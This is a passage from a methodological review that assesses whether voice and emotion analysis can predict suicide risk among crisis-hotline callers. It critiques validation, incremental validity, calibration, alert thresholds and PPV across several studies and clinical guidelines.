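The simplest check is to compare the experts' emotion labels between callers who did and did not go on to suicidal behaviour, without using the classifier. If accurate labels don't separate the groups, a better classifier won't help. Wang and colleagues could have made this comparison, because all 105 callers in their labelled data had completed 12 months of follow-up, but they don't report it. Shen and colleagues made it for 48 callers, and only numbness differed significantly.

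**Convergent validity** means that a score agrees with other measures of the same thing. For predicted emotion, those measures should include callers' own ratings and listeners' labels, and validators should report agreement with each separately. Hotlines can easily collect callers' ratings, since some already ask callers to rate their distress and hopefulness. If callers rate themselves at the start and end of a call, validators can also test whether the tool's score falls when a caller reports feeling better. If the tool's scores match listeners' labels but not callers' ratings, the tool measures how callers sound, and its documentation should describe it that way.

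**Discriminant validity** means that a score does not merely duplicate a measure of something else, in this case depression. In an invented example, a tool's score correlates 0.30 with suicidal ideation and 0.40 with depression, and depression correlates 0.60 with ideation. The partial correlation gives the link between the score and ideation among people who are equally depressed:

(0.30 − 0.40 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.40²)(1 − 0.60²)) = 0.06 / 0.73 = 0.08

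Depression accounted for almost all of the original correlation. A tool like this might still help a service that has no other measure of depression, but it shouldn't be described as detecting suicide risk. Validators should make the same calculation for call length, because it differed so much between the EMASS groups.

**Distressed controls** are people who are about as upset as the high-risk group but not suicidal. Without them, a tool that measures only distress can appear to detect suicide risk. For example, if healthy people average 0 on the tool's scale, distressed controls 1.5 and suicidal people 1.7, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, the tool separates suicidal people from healthy people with an AUC of 0.89, but from distressed controls with an AUC of only 0.56.

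A hotline's own records can provide distressed controls. In the Chinese study of pandemic calls, 458 of the 1,154 callers reported no suicidal ideation, so researchers could match callers with ideation to callers without it who rated their distress about the same. Some callers who deny ideation will be concealing it, which is a reason to confirm the groups with follow-up. If the true AUC is 0.65, showing that predictions are better than chance would take about 53 people in each group.

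All of these comparisons need a plan written in advance that names the emotions, how they will be summarised over a call and the expected direction of the difference. Researchers can explore on one set of callers first, then test the chosen measure, unchanged, on another. For EMASS, that would mean applying the average of the same five standard deviations to new patients and comparing them with psychiatric controls instead of healthy ones.

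## Comparing emotion features with other predictors

An emotion score could pass all of those checks and still be no use to a hotline, because the counsellor already knows a great deal about the caller. Incremental validity is how much a measure improves prediction when added to the information a service already has. An emotion score's own AUC doesn't measure this, since the score may only duplicate information already on record.

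The obvious alternatives to emotion features are the caller's words, a model that predicts risk directly from the audio, a short questionnaire and the counsellor's judgement. Counsellors at the Beijing hotline already record much of what an emotion classifier would try to detect. According to Song and colleagues, the hotline's scale gives a point each for hopelessness, psychological distress and severe depression, and the depression element alone takes 11 questions.

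Software calculates the emotion score from the recording, so the score can't contain any information that the recording lacks. With unlimited data, a model that predicts risk directly from the recording would therefore do just as well without the score. With a few hundred callers whose outcomes are known, emotion features may still help, because the emotion model has learned from thousands of labelled segments. If that is why they help, their advantage should shrink as the number of such callers grows. A validator can check this by repeating the comparison with training sets of different sizes.

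### Nested models on the same people

The usual test compares two models, the larger of which contains everything in the smaller. For a hotline they could be:

- Model A: log-odds of suicidal behaviour = b₀ + b₁ × counsellor's score
- Model B: log-odds of suicidal behaviour = b₀ + b₁ × counsellor's score + b₂ × emotion score

To test whether an emotion score adds to the other predictors, a researcher fits two models to the same callers, one with the score and one without, and doubles the difference in their log-likelihoods, which measure how well each model fits. If the emotion score adds nothing, a result above 3.84 occurs about 5% of the time. This test works for one or two predictors chosen in advance. A machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs will nearly always fit its training data better when given more inputs, so such models have to be compared on callers held out of training.

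Both models should score the same held-out callers, and the researcher can resample those callers to get a confidence interval for the difference in AUC. An unusually easy or difficult set of callers affects both models, so much of its effect cancels out when their AUCs are subtracted. Comparing an AUC of 0.80 in one paper with 0.75 in another doesn't remove this effect, because the callers differ. The researcher can use the same method to compare a series of models, starting with the counsellor's score and adding the transcript, then the direct acoustic features, then the emotion features.

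For two scores that follow bell curves, the gain has a simple formula. Let d₁ and d₂ be how far each score separates the two groups of callers, in standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between the scores among callers with the same outcome. The best combination of the two separates the groups by D, where

D² = d₁² + (d₂ − r·d₁)² / (1 − r²)

The Beijing counsellors' ratings had a weighted sensitivity of 56.4% and a specificity of 74.9%, which corresponds to a d₁ of about 0.83 and an AUC of 0.72. For the emotion score, I assume a d₂ of 0.4, the difference in emotional change rate that Wang and colleagues observed. This assumption is generous because the difference was not statistically significant.

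| Correlation between the two scores | AUC of the counsellor's score alone | AUC of both together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

If the emotion score has a correlation of 0.48 (d₂ divided by d₁) with the other predictor, it adds nothing to the prediction, although its AUC is 0.61 by itself. A correlation that high is plausible, because in the Beijing calls that Shen and colleagues studied, the frequency of despair labels correlated 0.54 with the counsellor's risk score, though that figure pools all callers.

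Studies also need many callers to detect small gains. With a correlation of 0.3, a study would need roughly 750 callers with later suicidal behaviour and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The Beijing hotline has records on that scale, but most services don't.

### Sound, words and both together

*Acoustic and language analysis of speech for suicidal ideation among US veterans* contains the most complete comparison of sound and words. The 124 veterans, all with Gulf War Illness, used a tablet app to record answers to open-ended questions about their health. Software transcribed the recordings, and the researchers calculated 679 features, 508 of them acoustic. They kept 15, of which 11 described sound and four described language, such as the use of possessive pronouns.

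They then trained six algorithms on each type of feature and on both together, keeping all of a veteran's recordings in the same fold. The table gives the AUC for detecting suicidal ideation reported on the PHQ-9.

| Algorithm | Words | Sound | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Random forest | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
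| Support vector machine | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Extreme gradient boosting | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Deep neural network | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Adding sound to models that used only words raised the AUC by 0.12 on average, while adding words to models that used only sound raised it by only 0.01. The random forest's headline AUC of 0.80 is 0.02 above that of the best sound-only model. The standard deviation of the AUC across folds ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, so a gap of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

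This looks encouraging for voice analysis, but the recordings gave the language model little text to work with. The average recording had 71 words and lasted 44 seconds, far less than a hotline call would provide. The researchers also don't say whether they repeated the selection of the 15 features within each training fold, so leakage may have inflated the scores somewhat.

The researchers used four commercial and free text-analysis tools to score the transcripts for sentiment and tones such as sadness, fear and anger. None of those scores differed significantly between recordings made with and without suicidal ideation, and none was among the 15 features they kept. They point out that such tools had been trained mostly on reviews and tweets. The study did not include emotion scores from the sound of the voice, so it doesn't show whether those would add anything to the acoustic features.

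The study also does not compare the voice features with a questionnaire. The label came from the ninth item of the PHQ-9, so the other eight items were available for every recording. Comparing a model that used those eight answers with one that also used the voice features would have shown whether a clinic that already uses the questionnaire gains anything by recording its patients.

Other researchers have found that words add more. Marie and colleagues summarise a study by Pestian and colleagues of 379 people who were suicidal, mentally ill but not suicidal, or neither. The AUC rose from 0.76 with sound alone to 0.87 with words added, though elsewhere the review gives 0.79 and 0.92 for the same comparison. In a second study, with 90 people, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.72. Neither comparison shows how much sound adds to words, which is what a hotline needs to know because its counsellors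 always hear the words.

Progress in analysing text also raises the standard for voice tools. *Estimating suicide risk from text* (Michalowski, 2026) describes a tool from MIT's McGovern Institute that estimates risk from written language. A hotline could run similar software on automatic transcripts of its calls, without analysing the voice.

### Adolescents and the SpeechWellness challenge

Researchers can compare methods fairly only if they test them on the same people, but they usually can't because the recordings are confidential. The first SpeechWellness Challenge, a competition on detecting suicide risk, provides a shared dataset and common performance measures. According to Marie and colleagues, the dataset contains speech from 600 Chinese adolescents who spoke spontaneously, read aloud and described emotional expressions.

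The three tasks could help separate the effects of voice from those of words. When everyone reads the same passage, the words are nearly constant, so a classifier has to rely on the voice and on how fluently the person reads. If emotion features helped on spontaneous speech but not on the reading task, that would suggest they reflected what people said. The comparison is imperfect because reading aloud may also suppress the emotion that a tool is supposed to detect.

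In an earlier study of 1,179 people, Cui and colleagues used Whisper and a large language model on spontaneous speech, and their best system was 80.7% accurate. They set aside a tenth of the participants for testing, about 118 people, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 87%. The system combined sound and words, and its overall score doesn't show how much either contributed. To measure what emotion adds, an entrant in the SpeechWellness Challenge would have to submit the same system with and without emotion features.

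### Differences between people and changes within one person

*Acoustic Analysis of Speech for Screening for Suicide Risk* compares two models. One used a single recording to estimate whether a patient was at high risk compared with other patients. The other used two recordings of the same patient, made two months apart, to estimate whether that patient had become worse. The researchers expected the second model to do better because much of the difference between people's voices comes from anatomy.

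All 104 patients attended a mood disorder clinic at Seoul National University Hospital, and 92 had bipolar disorder. Patients who scored 15 or more on the Beck Scale for Suicide Ideation questionnaire counted as high risk. The first model used 12 acoustic features plus age, sex and past suicide attempts, and had an AUC of 0.62. The researchers didn't report a model with only age, sex and past attempts, so the contribution of the acoustic features is unknown.

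The two groups' published averages from the first visit allow a rough check. The last column below assumes that each measure follows a bell curve.

| Measure at the first visit | High-risk patients (68) | Low-risk patients (30) | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (depression questionnaire) | 17.7 | 10.7 | 0.80 |
| Hamilton scale (depression, rated by a clinician) | 18.4 | 13.8 | 0.77 |
| Beck Anxiety Inventory (questionnaire) | 27.3 | 15.2 | 0.71 |
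| Age in years | 28.5 | 34.7 | 0.66 |

By this estimate, age alone separated the groups about as well as the model that combined age with voice. The two depression scales have an unfair advantage because both include a question about suicidal thoughts, but the anxiety questionnaire has no such question and also did better than the voice model. The comparison is rough, since the model's AUC came from cross-validation on all 348 recordings. Still, before recording patients, a clinic would want evidence that adding voice analysis to these questionnaires improves prediction.

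The second model's results initially seemed to confirm what the researchers expected. Between the first and second visits, 22 of 77 patients got worse, meaning that their ideation score rose by at least 25% or that they attempted suicide or harmed themselves. The model identified 15 of the 22 and wrongly flagged nine of the other 55. Its accuracy was 79%, compared with 71% for predicting that nobody would get worse.

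The researchers then applied the same model to changes between the second and fourth months:

| | First two months | Next two months |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 77 | 55 |
| Worsening detected | 15 of 22 | 4 of 17 |
| False alarms | 9 of 55 | 8 of 38 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 62% |
| Accuracy of assuming nobody gets worse | 71% | 69% |
| AUC | 0.67 | 0.56 |

In the later period, the model did worse than assuming that nobody would deteriorate. (The F1 of 56.8% printed for this period must be a mistake, because these counts give 28%.)

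Medication may explain the model's performance. In the first two months, doctors raised the average antipsychotic dose by the equivalent of 2.7 mg of aripiprazole among patients who got worse and lowered it by 3.8 mg among the others. If these dose changes were normally distributed, they alone would have separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.65, close to the model's 0.67. In the next two months, the dose changes did not differ significantly between the groups, and the model's performance fell. Antipsychotics can alter the voice, so the model may have detected the drugs' effects. With so few patients, this is only a suspicion, and the researchers say they could not control for medication.

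This doesn't rule out tracking changes within one person. Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast using smartphone screenshots in *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*. Their models predicted ideation usefully after training on a person's earlier screenshots, but were near chance (an AUC of about 0.50) on people they had not seen. A simple keyword search reached an AUC of 0.62 on new people. An outpatient clinic could collect the earlier data that a personalised model needs, but an anonymous hotline usually can't.

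### A speech model against the counsellor's scale

The 2024 study by Song and colleagues comes closest to testing speech analysis against a counsellor's judgement. Of 8,838 callers to the Beijing hotline, 746 showed suicidal behaviour in the following 12 months. The researchers took those 746 and a random 803 of the others, and kept the first 30 minutes of each call. Whisper turned every 30-second chunk into a set of numbers, and the researchers trained a second network to learn how the chunks related to each other and to predict both the later behaviour and the scores on the counsellor's scale.

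On 310 test callers, half of whom showed suicidal behaviour, the model's F1 was 71.15%, compared with 68.75% for the scale. The published precision and recall are enough to reconstruct the counts:

| | Counsellor's scale | Speech model | Flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with later suicidal behaviour (of 155) | 121 | 132 | 155 |
| Flagged, without it (of 155) | 76 | 84 | 155 |
| Callers classified correctly (of 310) | 200 | 203 | 155 |
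| F1 | 68.75% | 71.15% | 66.67% |

Compared with the scale, the model detected 11 more of the callers who went on to suicidal behaviour and raised eight more false alarms, so it was right about three more callers overall. F1 makes the difference look larger because it does not count callers whom a tool correctly leaves unflagged. Flagging everyone, which requires no information about the callers, would have given an F1 of 66.67%. Both methods scored within five points of that, and four of the other eight speech models that the researchers tried scored below it.

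Part of the gain comes from the model's lower cut-off. A score of 8 or more on the scale counted as high risk, but a hotline could lower that cut-off. If the scores follow bell curves, the scale would have detected about 127 of the 155 callers at a cut-off that raised 84 false alarms, five fewer callers than the model detected.

The published 95% confidence interval for the model's F1, 71.01% to 71.34%, is far too narrow for a sample of 310 people. It is probably the interval for an average over many resamples. An interval for the score itself would be about 66% to 76%, which includes the scale's result.

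For a hotline, the important callers are the 34 with later suicidal behaviour whom the scale missed. Based on the published totals, the model could have detected anywhere from 11 to all 34 of them. If it detected 11, it also detected every caller with later suicidal behaviour whom the scale had flagged. If it detected all 34, it missed 23 callers whom the scale had caught, and the two methods would complement each other well. A table of how the two methods' flags overlapped would show how much the speech features add to the scale, and so would a model that used both as inputs. Song and colleagues list such a model as future work.

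Even if the model clearly outperformed the scale, that would not show that emotion recognition was responsible. Counsellors ask the scale's questions during the part of the call that the model analysed, so the recording contains the answers. Whisper is a transcription model, so its features capture words as well as tone. The passages that the model weighted most heavily covered many of the scale's topics, including mood, sleep and past attempts. The model may largely be an automatic version of the scale. That could be valuable when a counsellor hasn't had time to finish the questions, but it's a different benefit from detecting something the counsellor missed.

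### Repeated self-report by smartphone

Asking people directly remains a strong alternative to emotion features, especially when they answer frequent questions on a phone. *Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment, patient self-report, and health records*, by Nock, Millner and colleagues, studied 1,818 people who came to an emergency department with psychiatric problems. For predicting suicide attempts within a month, models based on health records had an AUC of 0.71, and models based on patients' own answers had an AUC of 0.76. Combining the sources raised the AUC to 0.77, a gain of about 0.01 over patients' answers alone. Researchers could add voice recordings to the same comparison.

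*Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (2026), a news article from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, describes a newer project led by the psychologist Matthew Nock. The project followed more than 600 people, including adults who had received emergency psychiatric treatment and adolescents aged 12 to 19 who had been hospitalised for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. After discharge, an app offered them six surveys a day for three months, then one a day for three more.

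Each survey had 20 questions, answered on a slider from 0 to 10. Three covered suicidal urges, intent and the ability to resist the urges, and the other 17 covered feelings, such as whether people felt hopeless, trapped, agitated or isolated. The researchers also used how long people took to open and complete each survey. They reported predicting 75% of suicide attempts in the week before they happened, or 87% when they also counted hospital admissions to prevent an attempt.

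The 75% is hard to interpret because the article gives no false-alarm rate. Flagging three out of every four weeks at random would also catch about 75% of attempts, whereas catching that many by flagging one week in 20 would be impressive. More than 100 participants never completed a full survey, so a service would also need to know how the model handles people who don't respond. The app also alerted staff when someone reported high intent, so some correct warnings may have led to help that prevented an attempt.

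Agitation was a much stronger warning sign than depression, and the likelihood of an attempt was 11% higher for each extra point on the agitation slider. If that effect is the same along the whole slider, someone at 10 is about 2.8 times as likely to attempt suicide as someone at 0 (1.11¹⁰). An emotion classifier that only recognises sadness would miss this warning sign. A classifier that rates arousal may not solve the problem, because El-Tawil and colleagues found that such ratings hardly matched what speakers said they felt. On present evidence, a slider measures agitation much more directly than speech analysis does.

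The two methods suit different situations. Nock's participants had agreed to months of questions after a known crisis, while a hotline usually has one call from a stranger. A voice tool could also be useful for people who stop answering surveys or conceal their thoughts. *Accuracy of Passive Cellphone Data in Predicting Adolescent Suicide Risk* offers some support for using data that don't depend on disclosure. In this pilot study of 33 high-risk adolescents, records of phone use predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour better than self-report or clinical assessment did. The sample is too small to outweigh the larger studies, and the study measured phone use rather than speech. Harvard FAS mentions that Nock's group is also studying voice. If participants recorded a short voice diary with each survey, researchers could measure how much the recordings add to the survey answers and whether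 they help on days when the answers are missing.

### What the systematic reviews conclude

Three systematic reviews of this research present weaker evidence than their shared description of it as "promising" suggests, partly because the same few datasets keep reappearing.

Fifteen of the 21 studies in Iyer and Meyer's review use one of two old collections of recordings. Eight use a Vanderbilt University database and seven use a collection by Silverman and Silverman. Even if the other six studies each had their own recordings, the review would cover only eight sources. If one of the two collections had, say, been recorded with a different microphone for the high-risk group, up to eight papers would report the same false finding, and a reader would take that as replication. The reviewers rated no study as having a low risk of bias. They still saw promise, particularly for telephone services,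 the setting in which they and a colleague had reported the near-perfect Australian results.

Jordan and colleagues rated most of the 14 studies they reviewed at low risk of bias on every criterion except patient selection, on which five had a high risk. Those five included all three studies of suicide risk, which covered the US veterans, the Augsburg patients and the EMASS phone calls. The reviewers still conclude from these three studies that the methods can be useful for identifying patients at high risk of suicide.

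The review rated studies with QUADAS-2, which is also poorly suited to machine learning. It was designed for diagnostic tests and has no question about whether the same speakers appear in the training and test data. The review presents a rise in accuracy on depression, from 69% in a 2013 study to 98% in a 2023 one, as a sign of progress. The later study used the DAIC-WOZ interviews, on which Yeh and colleagues came close to 98% only when the test speakers were also in the training data. The 2023 study may not have that flaw, but its score needs checking before anyone counts it as progress.

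Jordan and colleagues also found that few studies use the two-stage route from speech to emotion to diagnosis. Most predict a diagnosis directly from sound, so the review's overall results mainly describe direct acoustic models. The review recommends the two-stage route because clinicians can interpret it more easily, which is a reasonable argument but not one about accuracy.

Marie and colleagues cover the most studies, 33, of which 29 tested a classifier. Only one of the 29, the veterans study, used nested cross-validation, which keeps the tuning of a model separate from its testing. Thirteen of the 33 papers came from Vanderbilt University, so this review also depends to some extent on a few sources. The reviewers criticise small samples, inconsistent reporting and the lack of follow-up over time. They also call poor specificity a central weakness, because suicidal and depressed people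 share many vocal features. In some studies, classifiers were only about 60% accurate at separating suicidal people from depressed people who were not suicidal.

The review concludes that adding other kinds of data to acoustic features consistently helps, but this needs some caution. For the veterans, it reports that a random forest's AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.80, while logistic regression had already reached 0.78 with sound alone. The largest gain came from adding patients' histories in the 20-person Augsburg study. The combined model's performance could equally have come from the histories rather than the speech, and a model without the speech would have shown whether it did.

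Marie and colleagues see acoustic analysis as a complement to clinical expertise and leave the final decision with clinicians. To support even that role, a study would have to show that adding acoustic analysis to the clinician's assessment improves it. Song and colleagues had both kinds of data for 1,549 callers, so the Beijing hotline could run that test without recording more calls.

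## Setting an alert threshold and working out what an alert means

Before a hotline uses any of these models, it must choose a cut-off score above which the tool alerts the counsellor. The counsellor then needs to know how likely a flagged caller is to be at high risk. That likelihood depends on how rare high-risk callers are, as well as on the tool's sensitivity and specificity.

### What an alert means when high risk is rare

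The share of alerts that are correct, the PPV, follows from three numbers:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The best classifier in the northwest China study had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of about 0.74. If the prevalence of imminent risk is 2%, then 200 of 10,000 calls involve it. The tool flags 152 of these and misses 48. It also flags 26% of the other 9,800 calls, which makes 2,548 false alarms. Only 152 of the 2,700 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 5.6%.

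The same tool had a much higher PPV in the study, 64%, because 62 of the 164 calls that Su and colleagues selected (38%) were high-risk.

Crisis line records suggest that a few per cent of calls come from people at imminent risk of suicide. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, analysed data from the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 US crisis centres. In the largest dataset, counsellors rated the caller at imminent risk in 66,209 of 1,968,317 calls (3.4%). The rate in two smaller datasets was 2.8% to 3.2%. Crisis workers surveyed for *The impact of their role on telephone crisis support workers' psychological wellbeing* reported that suicide came up in 56.5% of their calls but was imminent in only 1%.

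| Calls at high risk | Correct alerts per 10,000 calls | Missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (crisis workers' survey) | 76 | 24 | 2,574 | 2.9% |
| 2% (example above) | 152 | 48 | 2,548 | 5.6% |
| 3.4% (988 Lifeline) | 258 | 82 | 2,512 | 9.3% |
| 38% (selected test calls) | 2,888 | 912 | 1,612 | 64% |

The prevalence also depends on what the service counts as risk. In one of the 988 datasets, counsellors also recorded that they had reduced the suicide risk in 13.7% of calls and did not need to send emergency services. Drapeau could not tell how many of these calls were also counted as imminent risk. If none were, and the tool was meant to flag them too, the prevalence would be about 17% and the PPV about 37%.

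These figures assume that the tool is as accurate on all callers as it was on the selected ones. Every caller in the northwest China study had talked about suicide, so nobody knows how often the tool would flag someone who phones about debt or loneliness.

The same calculation is quicker with the positive likelihood ratio. This is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), here 0.76/0.26 = 2.9, and an alert multiplies the odds that a caller is at high risk by this number. At a prevalence of 3.4%, the ratio would have to be about 28 for half of all alerts to be correct. If sensitivity stayed at 0.76, specificity would have to rise from 0.74 to about 0.97.

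### How well other models predict suicide

Models that use medical records have the same problem. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies with 35 million records. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the models flagged 45% of the people who died by suicide and 5% of those who did not. Because only about 0.7% of patients died by suicide within a year, the PPV was 6%. It was 17% for hospital-treated self-harm and 9% for the two outcomes combined.

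Studies that fix the number of cases and controls in advance can report a much higher PPV than the model would have in practice. One of the pooled studies, Edgcomb (2023), reported a PPV of 90% for self-harm in 600 children treated in emergency departments, 47% of whom were cases. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a prevalence of 2%, the PPV would be about 18%. Differences in prevalence help explain why the PPVs collected in *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data* range from 2% to 100%, and why their average, 41%, is a poor guide to the PPV in any real service.

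Shorter prediction periods lower the PPV further, because fewer events happen in them. According to Spittal and colleagues, about 6.5% of patients harm themselves in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, and 2.1% in the first four weeks. The rate would be much lower still for a hotline tool meant to predict self-harm in the next few hours.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its risk scores match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 10 in every 100 people scored at 10% risk have the outcome. AUC can't detect poor calibration because it depends only on how the scores rank callers, and halving every score leaves that ranking unchanged.

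Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model*, show that a model can rank people well but be poorly calibrated in a new population. OxSATS estimates the chance that someone who has self-harmed will die by suicide within 12 months. Its developers built it from Swedish registers, and this study applied it to 16,130 people who had come to a hospital in Oxford, England. It ranked them almost as well as it had ranked Swedish patients (0.73 against 0.77 on a measure similar to AUC), but it predicted about 186 deaths by suicide and 106 occurred. The suicide rate was lower in Oxford, and the hospital's data lacked one of the model's predictors.

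The researchers then adjusted the formula until predicted and observed deaths matched. They appear to have checked the adjusted version on the same patients, so a good match was almost guaranteed.

Voice classifiers are likely to be much further off, because researchers often train them on sets in which a quarter or half of the callers are high-risk. If only the proportion of high-risk callers differs between the training data and the service, a simple correction works:

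corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of high risk in the service / odds of high risk in the training data)

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of high- and low-risk callers gives someone a score of 0.70, which is odds of 2.33. On a hotline where 3.4% of callers are at high risk (odds of 0.035), multiplying the two gives corrected odds of 0.082, a risk of about 7.6%. A score of 0.50 corresponds to a risk of 3.4%, the average for all callers. A counsellor who read the 0.70 score as a 70% risk would overestimate the risk about ninefold.

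Researchers rarely make this correction. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 167 models. Developers had artificially balanced the training data for 41 of them and corrected for it afterwards in only one. They had checked calibration for only 15 of the 167.

### Choosing the cut-off from the costs

A service can work out its cut-off from two quantities. Let B be the good done by responding to a caller who is at risk, and H the harm done by responding to one who isn't. For a caller with risk p, responding does more good than harm if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means that the cut-off should be

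p = H / (H + B)

If helping one caller at risk is worth 19 unnecessary responses, the cut-off is 1/20, or 5%. If it is worth four, the cut-off is 1/5, or 20%. B includes only the harm that the response can prevent, so B is smaller and the cut-off higher when the available response does little good. Choosing these values is a moral judgement, and a hotline should make it with people who have used the service. The formula works only if the scores are calibrated.

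*Self‐harm in individuals with substance use disorders* reports results at four cut-offs for a well-calibrated model. Its figures imply that about 3.7% of people harmed themselves within the year, which is close to the share of 988 calls that involve imminent risk.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | False alarms per correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.3% | 17.6% | 4.3% | 22 |
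| 3% | 77.4% | 63.5% | 7.4% | 13 |
| 5% | 60.1% | 80.5% | 10.5% | 9 |
| 10% | 37.1% | 92.9% | 16.6% | 5 |

The last column can mislead a service considering a different cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from 10% to 5% finds more people, but each extra person found brings about 14 extra false alarms, not nine, because the newly flagged people have lower risks (between 5% and 10%) than those already flagged.

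Many researchers don't consider how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and simply choose the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity (the Youden index method). Iyer and colleagues did this for the Australian calls, 27% of which were at imminent risk. Choosing the cut-off this way in such a sample implies that one miss is as bad as 2.6 false alarms. With 3.4% at imminent risk, it implies that one miss is as bad as 28. Their cut-off was apparently a score of 0.51. Even if the scores had been calibrated in the study, so that 0.51 meant a 51% risk, the same score would correspond to a risk of only about 9% on the 988 Lifeline.

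A cut-off set on balanced data can also overwhelm a service with alerts. Song and colleagues tested their speech model on equal numbers of Beijing callers with and without later suicidal behaviour, and 61% of its alerts were correct. In the full group from which they drew this sample, only 8.4% of callers showed such behaviour. The same cut-off would flag about 57% of that group, and only about 13% of the alerts would be correct.

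### Turning many segment scores into one alert

The figures of 0.76 and 0.74 are for single clips, but a hotline needs one decision per call. How a tool combines its segment scores can greatly change its accuracy. The table shows the results of two rules for combining scores on a call with ten segments, at two extremes. In one, errors on different segments are unrelated, and in the other, the tool gives every segment the same result.

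| Rule | Errors unrelated: high-risk calls flagged | Errors unrelated: other calls flagged | Same result throughout: high-risk calls flagged | Same result throughout: other calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert if any segment is flagged | Nearly 100% | 95% | 76% | 26% |
| Alert if at least six of ten are flagged | 93% | 2% | 76% | 26% |

Real calls fall somewhere in between, because a caller's voice stays much the same from one segment to the next. The six-of-ten rule therefore can't achieve its excellent result on real calls, and validators have to measure a tool's accuracy on whole calls because they can't calculate it from its accuracy on segments.

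The any-segment rule raises more false alarms as calls get longer. With 200 segments per call, about the Beijing average, a tool whose errors were independent across segments would raise a false alarm in 87% of calls even with 99% specificity per segment. Keeping false alarms to 5% of calls would require a specificity of about 99.97% per segment. The rule would also tend to flag people because they talked longer.

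Averaging segment scores, as Iyer and colleagues did, avoids this but can hide a short period of acute distress. If 15% of a caller's segments score 0.9 and the rest score 0.2, the average is about 0.31, which is below a cut-off of 0.5. A cut-off chosen for segments is also unsuitable for averages, because averages vary less.

A tool that works during the call checks the score repeatedly and can raise a false alarm at any check. Suppose each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the tool checks every two minutes for 20 minutes. The chance of at least one false alarm is 40% if the checks are independent and 5% if they always agree. On 10,000 calls with 3.4% at high risk, that is about 480 to 3,900 false alarms. Checking once at a fixed time, or requiring the score to stay high for several minutes, could reduce false alarms, but either rule delays the warning. A fair test would replay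 whole recorded calls with the exact alert rule and note when each alert appeared.

### What clinical guidance says

In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises clinicians not to use risk assessment tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who can be discharged. It also advises against sorting people into low, medium and high risk for these purposes. Instead, it recommends that clinicians assess what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

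NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) extends this advice to all mental health practitioners in England, including those in the voluntary sector. It calls static risk categories unacceptable because suicidal impulses can change within minutes. It also reports that 80% of people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services were rated at low or no risk at their last contact.

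The 80% figure is a strong argument against withholding care from people rated low-risk, but it doesn't show that the ratings contain no information. If 95% of patients were rated at low or no risk, the other 5% would account for 20% of the deaths, and their risk would be almost five times that of the lower-rated patients.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) argue in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* that the guidance goes beyond its evidence. The NICE review of risk assessment included only two studies, both comparing the judgements of different kinds of staff. The committee relied mainly on its own experience and did not recommend further research. NHS England then applied the conclusions to a wider population without a new review. Fazel helped develop the OxRisk prediction tools and declares this as a competing interest, but the paper's description of the evidence review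 is easy to check.

The critics also oppose services adopting untested models. They prefer the 2024 guideline of the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense, which supports screening with validated tools but describes the effect of prediction models on suicide rates as still unknown.

The two large reviews from 2025 also seem to disagree. Seyedsalehi and colleagues identified five models that performed well on new patients, while Spittal and colleagues found the models as a group too inaccurate for screening or for allocating treatment. The first team looked at ranking and calibration, and the second put more weight on sensitivity and PPV. A model that correctly gives people a 6% risk is well calibrated, but flagging those people gives a low PPV. Whether a 6% risk is worth acting on depends on what the service would do about it.

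### When a low PPV is acceptable

Defenders of these tools argue that it is acceptable for most alerts to be false if responding to them takes little effort and does no harm. An alert might only prompt the counsellor to ask one more question about suicide. On 10,000 calls with 3.4% at high risk, the voice tool would raise 2,770 alerts, 258 of them for callers at high risk. If each alert led to two extra minutes of conversation, counsellors would spend about 92 more hours on calls.

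Some evidence suggests that alerts can prompt such questions. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 561 patients in clinics that did not screen everyone. When a model based on records estimated a high risk, showing clinicians a pop-up led to more in-person assessments than showing a notice that did not interrupt them. The trial doesn't show whether the extra assessments prevented any suicidal behaviour, and the researchers want larger trials that also account for the burden of alerts. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in three US health systems that will measure the effect of a risk model on suicide attempts.

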